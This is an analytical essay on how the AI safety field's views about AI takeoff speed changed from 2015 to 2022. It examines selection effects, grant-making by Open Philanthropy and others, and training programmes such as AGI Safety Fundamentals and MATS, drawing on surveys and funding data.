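People can also be outside the field because they haven't heard the argument for it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two large machine learning conferences. Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Quantitative Analysis of Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* that only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at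 some point in the conversation.

Those 55 included 30 people who had not heard of alignment before, a little over half of everyone new to the subject. The share was only slightly higher, at somewhat under two-thirds, among people who had heard of it. Many researchers outside the field had never heard of alignment, rather than having considered the argument and dropped out, and they were nearly as open to it as those who already knew something about it.

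Because the arguments filter who joins, surveys of knowledge and concern are hard to interpret. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by teaching the concepts. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but people who thought the first argument they heard was weak would also have had little reason to learn the vocabulary.

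Five to six months after their interviews, 42 of the 82 interviewees who answered a follow-up email told Gates that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new at work because of it. The question covered changes in either direction, though, and people who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to answer yes than people who had.

Whether people accepted the arguments also only loosely predicted whether they wanted to do the work. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that expecting AGI to happen at all was nearly a prerequisite for concern. Beyond that, researchers mostly wanted to know whether there were projects close to their existing interests and skills. Of the 50 people who gave an opinion on both the alignment argument and doing alignment research, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested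 in such research or already doing it, as were 31% of those who rejected it. Gates tended not to ask unconvinced people about working on alignment, so those who did answer may have been unusually open to it. Even so, the figures suggest that arguments are only part of what decides who joins.

### A second reason to join

The argument for danger that people were most likely to hear in 2015 relied on a sudden jump in capability. As late as 2019, a commenter on Trammell's post complained that the most prominent advocates still each relied too heavily on the one argument they trusted most, such as an intelligence explosion or a fast takeoff. A listener who found that argument weak would have left before hearing any other reason to worry. The gradualist essays of 2018 provided another reason.

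A new argument could change a field's average view by changing who joins, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people might consider working on AI safety, of whom 200 expect a fast takeoff and 800 a gradual one, and none of them ever changes their mind about it. While the only case for danger depends on a sudden jump, half of the 200 join and none of the 800 do, so all 100 members of the field expect a fast takeoff. Then somebody publishes a case for danger under gradual progress, and a quarter of the 800 join. The field now has 300 members, of whom 100, or 33%, expect a fast takeoff.

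Because the stayers' views didn't change, the whole 67-point fall is an entry effect, whether the entrants are compared with the stayers' original view or their final one. The size of the fall depends on how many gradualists the new case attracts. If a tenth of them join, 56% of the field expects a fast takeoff; if half join, 20% does, the same share as among the 1,000 candidates. On these numbers, the later field is closer than the unusual early one to what informed people thought all along.

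The 200 gradualists who joined in the example had presumably been persuaded that gradual progress could be dangerous, but a poll about takeoff would not show that change. The 2018 essays could therefore have changed the field a great deal without persuading anyone who expected a fast takeoff to expect a gradual one.

Testing whether the real field changed this way would require knowing what people expected before they joined, perhaps from application forms or old blog posts, sorted by year of joining. If the filter explains most of the change, people who joined after 2018 would already have expected gradual progress before they had much contact with the field. Some of them should remember reading *Superintelligence* when it came out, disbelieving the part about a sudden jump, and doing something else for a few years. If most newcomers instead arrived expecting a jump, or with no opinion,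 and came to expect gradual progress later, then something persuaded them after they joined.

### Who counts as a member

A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested that the group's boundaries had moved, rather than its population. The commenter wrote that some people in 2010 surely thought the main risk from AI was that bad people would use it. These people were just "inside the fence more than before", and had not recently come into existence or begun to speak up.

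In the invented example, the 200 gradualists might have spent ten years studying the misuse of AI at universities and think tanks, without ever changing jobs. The share of the field that expects a fast takeoff would still fall from 100% to 33% as soon as people began to count misuse as part of AI safety.

A broader definition could take in many more people. Shermohammed and Gates report that 17 of the 97 researchers in the 2022 interviews brought up being more concerned about misuse than about misaligned AI. If that is typical of people who submit papers to the big conferences, researchers with this concern far outnumber the few hundred who worked on AI safety that year. Most of them don't work on misuse, but including even a small fraction of them would affect the average. The disputes over which think-tank staff belong in the 2022 headcount involve the same problem on a smaller scale.

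Widening the definition wouldn't necessarily make the field more gradualist. The commenter noted that concern about AI arms races, one of the newer topics, assumes that sudden growth in capability would give the first mover an advantage. And one of the older topics, whether an AI's values stay stable when it modifies itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth.

Boundary change is the easiest of these processes to test for, because a researcher can hold the definition fixed. They could apply the 2022 definition to people who were active in 2015 and find out what those people thought about takeoff. If many of them already expected gradual progress, part of the apparent shift comes from the change in definition.

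### People who stop worrying

Gradual progress can also be a reason not to join. One participant in the 2019 discussion expected that the smaller accidents of a gradual takeoff would give enough warning. Many of Gates's interviewees gave similar reasons for rejecting the alignment argument. They said that the problems would get solved in the normal course of AI development, or that developers would test systems before releasing them.

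In the 2023 debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045. People who expect powerful AI this century and then centuries of human control have little reason to become AI safety researchers, so a poll of the field will miss most of them.

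Suppose that half of the 800 gradualists in the example believe that gradual progress will keep AI safe. None of them joins, so the 200 gradualists who join all come from the other 400. As before, 33% of the field expects a fast takeoff. But everyone in the field is worried about AI, compared with at most 600 of the 1,000 candidates. A pollster would find that members who expect a gradual takeoff are just as likely to be worried as members who expect a fast one. This would not show that the speed of takeoff has little bearing on the danger, because the poll would leave out the gradualists who thought it did and therefore never joined.

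The same filter can hide changes of mind among existing members. Suppose the 100 original members all expect a fast takeoff when first polled. Fifty of them then come to expect gradual progress, and 25 of those 50 conclude that AI will be safe and leave. A second poll would show that 25 of the 75 remaining members, or a third, had changed their minds, although half of the original members had. The accounting would miss the other 25 conversions, and the exit effect would be zero because the leavers held the same view as everyone else at the first poll. If this happened often in the real field, the persuasion account deserves more credit than surveys of current members would suggest.

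Some people stay in the field even though they are fairly relaxed about the danger. One safety researcher who commented on Adamczewski's essay expected humanity to cope with alignment failures under gradual progress, but thought the work was worth doing anyway because AI would have such large effects. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate considered even a 1% risk high. Still, low estimates of the danger probably make people less likely to join or stay.

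Measuring this would require interviewing former members and people who considered joining but decided against it, and asking what they expected from takeoff and when that changed. People who left because they had stopped worrying should report that their views changed before they left, while those who left for other reasons, such as burnout, should have had much the same views as the colleagues who stayed.

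## What funders paid for

Nearly everyone who joined AI safety between 2015 and 2022 needed to be paid, and for much of that time the largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its choices affected who could join and stay, so they may also have affected the field's average view of takeoff.

A funder can shift that average by paying people because of their views. It can also pay for research methods that people with those views tend to prefer, without asking anyone about takeoff. Both produce an entry effect. Even if a funder does neither, newcomers may adopt the opinions they think it holds. Some of that change is conversion, although no argument persuaded them, and some might be pretence.

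### The 2015 competition

The first formal competition for AI safety grants began in 2015, after Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit then run by volunteers. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million. Musk's donation covered roughly $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

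Three of the winning teams worked on AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, one worked on systems that explain their decisions, and others studied autonomous weapons or the economic effects of AI. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant for work on aligning superintelligent systems with human values. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of its donors, shows a total of $250,252 from the Future of Life Institute. MIRI therefore received at most 4% of the money, although it was one of the two main centres of the field.

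So most of the money went to people outside the field's old centres, but there is little sign that anyone was looking for gradualists. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was too early to know which research would matter, and that it wanted a wide range of approaches. It praised the judges for favouring neither mainstream academics nor existing safety researchers. Deep learning, which later dominated the field, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly because the organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have led some strong groups to withdraw.

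The competition also showed how readily applicants adapt to a funder. The hint about $100,000 pushed budgets down, and many applicants agreed to spread their projects over more years when Open Philanthropy suggested it. Open Philanthropy noticed the same pressure on the Future of Life Institute, which had a reason to present the proposals favorably because it was asking Open Philanthropy for money. It is much harder to find out whether anyone's opinions changed to suit a funder than to see that a budget did.

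### Open Philanthropy's yearly totals

According to a dataset of 323 events in the field's history that a LessWrong user compiled in 2026, Open Philanthropy spent $1.19 million on technical safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Its spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. A handful of grants account for nearly all of the early totals.

| Year | Reported total | Large grants that year | Their share of the total |
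|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19m | Future of Life Institute, $1.19m | 100% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.56m; MIRI, $0.5m | 92% |
| 2017 | $43.2m | OpenAI, $30m; MIRI, $3.75m | 78% |
| 2021 | $81.7m | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $11.96m; Redwood Research, $9.42m; Stanford, $1.5m; doctoral fellowships, $1m | 29% |

The peak in 2021 is harder to reproduce. The largest of the four grants in the table for that year is the renewal for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It is listed in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* by Good Ventures, one of the two organisations that created Open Philanthropy. The other three are listed in Open Philanthropy's grants database and its list of fellowship classes. The four grants leave about $58 million for other recipients. The database's labels make this hard to check. Grilo (2022), in *Open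 Philanthropy's AI grants*, found 107 grants on the website under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but only three with that label in the downloadable file.

Grilo fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found that they rose by about $9 million a year after inflation. The totals vary so much from year to year that a trend this steep could plausibly be chance (p = 0.11). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the main funders, explains that they vary because Open Philanthropy often makes grants that last several years, and the whole sum appears in the year of the award. Spreading the 2017 grants to OpenAI and MIRI over their three years would cut that year's total from $43.2 million to $20.7 million.

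Even that is more than twice the roughly $9 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated the whole field spent in 2017. Part of the difference must come from the OpenAI grant, which was for general support at a time when OpenAI mostly did research on making AI more capable. Using the 2017 total to estimate how many safety researchers Open Philanthropy was paying would therefore give far too high a number.

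### OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a much larger partnership, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, arrived within 20 years. In that case, an organisation at the frontier would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

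Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Eleven months after the grant page appeared, Christiano published the best-known case for gradual takeoff. Still, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have given the $30 million in order to fund a gradualist research group. None of its stated reasons concern takeoff, and it would have wanted a seat on OpenAI's board whatever the staff thought about discontinuities. The friendships are more worrying as an indirect influence, because a funder who gets technical advice from housemates may come to share their assumptions without deciding to select for them.

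The $5,555,550 grant that founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 was aimed more at bringing people into the field. Open Philanthropy expected that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who headed the centre, would probably not have announced its creation without substantial new money.

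Russell's views mattered to Open Philanthropy, which thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar standing. This selected for the belief that AI could be dangerous, but the proposed research topics, such as how a machine could infer people's values from text and video, are useful whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade.

### The grants to MIRI

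If Open Philanthropy was funding people who expected a gradual takeoff, MIRI should have found it hard to get money, because its researchers argued that takeoff would be sudden. It did at first, and Open Philanthropy explained why at length.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI up to $1.5 million a year, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. MIRI submitted five recent results on agent foundations. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and eight outside academics shared the reviewing, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers thought the five results together were about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress,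 because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers.

Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It wanted to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs.

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI gave an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and counted this in its favour because it was probably good for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He was also the one who later argued most prominently against sudden takeoff, which people at MIRI believed in.

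MIRI's methods counted against it with Open Philanthropy. The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also believed that safety research worked best in close contact with cutting-edge machine learning, and MIRI's staff had very little experience with it.

The later grants were much larger.

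| Award | Amount | How Open Philanthropy arrived at the size |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | As a signal of limited support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | To cover about half of MIRI's budget, after one very favourable review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A committee decided |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | A committee combined its members' judgements |

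The outcome changed in 2017 because one reviewer, a highly regarded machine learning researcher, admired MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. But it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from everyone else's. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

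From 2019, these decisions were made by a committee that handled support for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists the committee as the grant's investigator. The committee was also the investigator for the 2020 grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote then that it saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for that year and the next.

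The four grants and $150,000 for a retraining programme total $14,756,250. MIRI lists $14,758,050 from Open Philanthropy, which is $1,800 more, so the record is close to complete for MIRI at least.

Open Philanthropy's annual support for MIRI grew severalfold during the years when belief in sudden takeoff became less common in the field. In 2021, MIRI also received $15.6 million from one anonymous cryptocurrency donor, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That was more than Open Philanthropy had given it in total. Yet McAleese counted only ten technical researchers at MIRI in 2022. Its small size at that point was not caused by a funder withdrawing support because of its views.

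### From foundations to experiments

Open Philanthropy's preference for research close to machine learning could still have changed the field's views indirectly. In an invented example, 80% of the mathematicians who want to work on AI safety expect a fast takeoff, but only 20% of the machine learning researchers do. If a funder pays for equal numbers of each, half the field will expect a fast takeoff. If it pays for nine machine learning researchers for every mathematician, only 26% will, even if the funder never asks anyone about takeoff. The effect would be much weaker if the two groups held similar views.

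The field moved from foundations and strategy toward technical safety. In the 2026 dataset, foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations and broad philosophical work on the future, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60% in the later period.

Neither figure comes from the years 2015 to 2022, and the earlier one is based on only nine events. The compiler also collected recent events in much more detail and warns that the counts don't measure how much happened. The years in between show a similar but smaller change. From 2013 to 2016, 10 of the 27 events concerned broad philosophical work on global risks. In 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 33 events that don't involve money concerned experimental or applied work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and studying their internal workings.

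It is less clear that grants caused the change. The dataset attributes only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a trained model, but publications on it doubled from about 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021. Agent foundations received more money per paper than the field's average. These comparisons are rough, because general-support grants don't specify a topic and a keyword search misses much of the older theoretical work. Still, if donors had drawn the field towards experiments by paying for them, more of the recorded money would probably have gone to interpretability. Much of the interpretability research took place at Anthropic, which investors funded.

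### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from a cryptocurrency exchange and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave AI safety projects about $20 million by June and $32 million by August. The 2026 dataset has only $18.7 million in named grants. Recipients had to return many of the donations the fund made after 11 August.

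The FTX fund's grants show no obvious preference for one view of takeoff or one method. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research tool, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University, $490,000 for a course in machine learning safety, and $250,000 for AI Impacts to survey experts about when AI would surpass people. The fund also came too late to explain much. Researchers were already discussing the shift towards gradual takeoff in 2019, and someone who began a project with FTX money in spring 2022 had barely joined the field by the end of that year.

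### Yudkowsky's charge

On 20 December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more widely, of having let mistaken beliefs control funding, and named two. The first was that AGI was probably at least 30 years away, which Yudkowsky associated with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. The second was that the chance of ruin from AI was below 10%, and Yudkowsky's example was a report by Joe Carlsmith that put it at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying in person that these two reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to start from roughly those views.

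Yudkowsky invited people to prove this wrong by showing that Open Philanthropy had given dissenters control of substantial amounts of money, or put its reputation behind them, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Showing that it had tolerated dissenters wouldn't be enough.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* drew detailed replies on the forum LessWrong from people who had known Open Philanthropy at the time. One, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on Open Philanthropy's money, agreed that it was fair to attribute to the organisation, around 2020, a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher thought those beliefs made little difference to technical grants, because safety research done now matters less if AI arrives later or is easy to control. Grant-makers therefore almost always plan for more dangerous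 scenarios, even ones they think unlikely.

Another commenter went further. Many staff had put the risk above 10% and expected AI in less than 30 years, and this commenter thought most AI safety funding went to work aimed at those cases. As evidence, the commenter cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that assigning AI more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years was important to the priority Open Philanthropy gave it.

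Yudkowsky argued that if a funder says disaster is distant and unlikely, but worth some research just in case, it will get papers that do more harm than good. Asked how this could happen if the researchers were sincere, he blamed both selection effects and "researchers knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but did not estimate how much each contributed.

On technical grants, the older documents mostly support the replies. In 2017, when it had no reason to anticipate this dispute, Open Philanthropy gave special weight to AI within 20 years in its case for the OpenAI grant. The MIRI review counts even more against Yudkowsky's claim, because one of its objections to agent foundations was that the work would be of little use if deep learning succeeded soon. A funder planning for AI in 30 years or more would have had one less reason to turn the work down. MIRI announced its largest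 grant to date in 2020, the year of Cotra's report.

But most of the people replying had worked for Open Philanthropy, received its money or moved in the same circles, and Yudkowsky, as a founder of MIRI, also had an interest in the matter. The replies also contain much less about grants for public communication. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher did not know whether Open Philanthropy was unwilling to pay for work that promoted shorter timelines, but remembered few such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

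Commenters on another forum mostly discussed what people at Oxford had believed. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, ran an exercise in 2017 in which eight members of the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve showing when they expected AGI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. Owen Cotton-Barratt told Yudkowsky he thought the charge was overstated but right about the direction in which other people's beliefs differed from Yudkowsky's. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's date was for AI that raises world economic growth to 20–30% a year, which requires far more than building an AGI.

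None of this is directly about takeoff speed. Somebody can expect AGI in 2034 after years of steady progress, or in 2060 after a sudden jump. If there is a link, it is through the probability of ruin, because people who thought ruin likely often expected a fast takeoff too. A funder that avoided the most pessimistic researchers would therefore have funded fewer people who expected a fast takeoff, whether or not it cared about takeoff. Open Philanthropy published a report on takeoff itself, Tom Davidson's model, only in early 2023.

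### Whether newcomers adapted

Two participants in the dispute gave differing accounts of whether researchers felt pressure to share Open Philanthropy's beliefs. Yudkowsky remembered staff advising MIRI to address their premises. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, remembered asking an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion, which the employee withheld so that grantees wouldn't adopt it. Both accounts could easily be true of different staff in different years. The researcher found the refusal frustrating and accepted that people might have conformed anyway. The researcher thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy a lot, but probably more because of its reputation for careful thinking than because of its money.

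If that is right, people who adopted Open Philanthropy's views out of respect would have done so without a grant, and counting grants would not reveal this influence. Many newcomers also dealt with Open Philanthropy only indirectly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid individuals to retrain or start independent research, typically gave about $25,000 at a time. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Applicants who wanted to please funders might not have known whose opinions to imitate.

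### What the grants leave out

Open Philanthropy did not mention the speed of takeoff in its published reasons for its grants to OpenAI, MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute. It funded groups on both sides of the question. While supporting MIRI, it also gave $100,000 over two years, routed through MIRI, to AI Impacts, which argued in a 2018 review that a discontinuity was unlikely. A preference for machine learning over theory is much better documented than any preference for people who expected a gradual takeoff. If the funding did select for views on takeoff, it most likely did so by favoring certain research methods.

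Stated reasons are only part of the evidence, however. A reviewer who thinks sudden takeoff implausible may find research that assumes it less relevant, and sincerely describe this as a judgement about quality. Comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones who did work of similar quality but expected a different kind of takeoff could help show whether this happened. More than 250 teams failed to win a grant in 2015 alone. Open Philanthropy read many of their proposals but could not publish them, and applicants had no particular reason to mention takeoff anyway.

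Grants were also just one source of pay. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture cost about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The companies' researchers were hired because they impressed an employer, and grants databases don't list them.

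## Training programmes and hiring by AI companies

To get paid work in AI safety research, a newcomer first had to be chosen by a summer school organiser, a research mentor, or a manager at an AI company. These selectors mostly looked for ability in mathematics or machine learning, and machine learning mattered more over time.

As with grants, choosing people for machine learning skill would by itself have changed the field's average view of takeoff only if such people were already more gradualist than mathematicians. Newcomers without a firm view could also have adopted one from a reading list or from colleagues after joining.

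### Summer schools, camps and fellowships

The first regular way into the field was a summer school for people who might do MIRI's kind of research. In July 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, held a three-week programme for MIRI. It was free and required an interview, and the organisers would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. One organiser noticed interest from many strong mathematicians who would have been harder to attract before.

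By 2018 the programme, advertised that year as *AI Summer Fellows Program*, had room for a little over 20 people, who practised research alongside MIRI's staff. The 2019 announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to apply and offered a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety". About every two months, MIRI and CFAR also ran five-day workshops with more focus on computer science.

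About 100 people attended the field's first training programme between 2015 and 2019, roughly 20 each summer. MIRI had only about 10 technical researchers in 2022, so most attendees who worked on AI safety by then did so elsewhere. If teachers pass on their opinions, the programme pushed newcomers towards MIRI's belief in sudden takeoff.

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts applicants into small teams that work under a research mentor for a few weeks and then write up what they found. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used a survey and career tracking to estimate that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb Research disclosed that both its directors had attended the camp, although a third person investigated independently. Alumni include the two founders of Apollo Research, which tests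 AI models for deception. What participants learned about takeoff probably depended on their mentor and team.

Two other early routes drew on people who had already chosen computer science. Interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI worked on a research project with a mentor. Open Philanthropy's fellowship, whose first class in 2018 had seven members, paid doctoral students in machine learning and related subjects. A university had therefore judged each fellow's technical ability before any safety funder saw the application. Interns and fellows also spent far more time with colleagues than with any syllabus, so colleagues had more opportunity to influence their views on AI takeoff.

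### A course for hundreds of people

None of these routes took more than a few dozen people at a time. That changed in 2021 with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that grew out of a conversation between Richard Ngo and an organiser of Cambridge's effective altruism group. The city's only regular AI safety activity was a reading group whose members had large, random gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers tended to come once and not return. Ngo offered to write a curriculum. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduces him as an OpenAI researcher working on governance and forecasting who was previously a research engineer at DeepMind.

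After a small trial for leaders of local groups, the organisers opened the course to everyone that summer. They expected about 50 applications, received more than 250 and accepted 168 people. The median age, among those who gave it, was 24. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course, reported 450 applications and 342 offers for 2022 in its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*. McAleese counted 363 technical and non-technical researchers that year, so a single round of the course offered places to nearly as many people as worked in the field.

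The programme did little to select for machine learning skill. The syllabus required no background in machine learning, only some fluency in statistics and mathematical notation. In 2021 the organisers ranked applicants by machine learning expertise, career stage and knowledge of AI safety, but used the rankings to put people in discussion groups with others at their level. Of the 28 people who led those groups, the organisers classed 11 as having the skills of a computer science undergraduate. Three had a doctorate in machine learning and one was a professional.

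Because admission was fairly open, the reading list matters more. The third week of Ngo's syllabus from late 2022 covers how AI could cause a catastrophe. The first required reading is an extract from a 2012 paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that AI progress will at some point speed up dramatically as AI improves itself. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* and Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky are optional further reading. In an earlier version of the syllabus, an essay by Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion was likewise required and *Takeoff Speeds* was optional.

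A researcher who had worked at two AI companies designed the field's largest course. Although belief in sudden takeoff was supposedly fading at the time, the researcher made an older argument for rapid acceleration required reading. Participants who did only the required reading would not have read the best-known case for gradual takeoff.

They did get some of it indirectly. Another required reading was Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe before any intelligence explosion. The third week also included part of a report by Ngo on what will determine whether people can control misaligned AI, including how fast AI develops. For those who read the optional essay, Ngo added a note that Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views were closer than they might seem.

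On research methods, the course leaned much more clearly towards machine learning. Most of the weeks on solutions covered ways of training or inspecting machine learning models. In late 2021, MIRI's work shared a week with interpretability. A year later, interpretability had its own week, while agent foundations shared the last week with governance and careers advice. One participant in the summer of 2021 reported that without the course they wouldn't have seen the importance of OpenAI's style of safety research, as opposed to MIRI's. A participant could easily finish the course with that view without having formed one about takeoff.

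### What the course changed

Eighty-three of the 168 participants in 2021 filled in a feedback form. Of these, 42% had become more concerned about AI risk during the course, 5% were less concerned and 49% were as concerned as before. Even if nobody who skipped the form became more concerned, about a fifth of all participants did.

A seven-week course can change what a fair number of people believe about AI. But the form had no question about takeoff, and participants could have become more concerned while holding either view of it. Some said they were more worried because they now understood many ways AI could go wrong. Others had noticed how few people were working on the problem, a reason unrelated to takeoff.

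There is also a little evidence about what people believed when they arrived. A participant in the first round had never considered that an AGI might not pursue goals at all, because popular introductions to the subject, including Yudkowsky's, seemed to assume it would. One of the readings led the participant to drop this assumption from the older literature after joining, though this is only one person and a different question.

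BlueDot Impact also estimated from application forms that 18 of its 342 participants in 2022 were already working on AI safety. An alumni survey and a search of online profiles suggested that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. Of the 105 who had started since, 85 had written on their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan.

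The organisers reported these figures themselves and had an interest in a high number. They conclude that the course led all 20 of the people who had not planned to join to do so, although their analysis supports this for only "most" of them. Some of the 105 must also have found their jobs after 2022, when many more were available, so they did not affect the field's average view in 2022.

Still, about four-fifths of the people who entered the field after the course had wanted to do so beforehand. Something earlier, perhaps a book, a student group or a blog, had already persuaded them that AI safety was worth a career. If that earlier influence also gave them a view on takeoff, the view did not originate in the course.

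### MATS and the bootcamp

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as a scholarship in machine learning for alignment theory. It pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, helped start it after leading one of the two trial groups for Ngo's course. A machine learning programme could therefore still introduce people to a MIRI researcher's way of thinking.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of alumni from the first four cohorts, 46% of whom replied. Those cohorts run to the summer of 2023, so many of the respondents were not yet in the field in 2022. People who had lost interest in AI safety probably had less reason to answer. Three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic doing pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data, and one of those two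 combined it with alignment work. Whether these three had left the field depends on how the field is defined, but their skills clearly suited both safety and capabilities work.

MATS later published a reading list on AI strategy that begins with a week on how AGI will arise. It includes Davidson's report on takeoff speeds as optional reading. That report came out in 2023, so the list must date from 2023 or later and doesn't show what the first scholars read.

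Redwood Research's bootcamp, which first ran in early 2022, taught people to build and train neural networks. It would have been a good place to test whether technical skill alone changes opinions. If participants came to expect gradual progress after several weeks of programming, without reading anything on the subject, the likely cause would be the skill or the company of other programmers. But the bootcamp and MATS, like the FTX Future Fund, came too late to explain much of the shift.

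### Working for an AI company

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employed about a fifth of technical safety researchers by 2022. Many of the jobs required the ability to write and debug machine learning code, because much of the work involved experiments on large models. The companies also hired for other skills. Ngo, for example, moved from engineering at DeepMind to forecasting at OpenAI.

Some of the best-known people on safety teams at AI companies came from independent institutes or universities. Jan Leike was at the Future of Humanity Institute before he worked at DeepMind and then led alignment research at OpenAI. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind after a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI.

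People also moved from AI companies to independent organisations. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, came from an AI company, as did several of its researchers. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Hilton, who now runs it, worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 (he is not the Hilton who estimated the field's size for 80,000 Hours). A comparison of company and independent researchers in 2022 would therefore have attributed some people's views to the wrong group, if they had formed those views in an earlier job.

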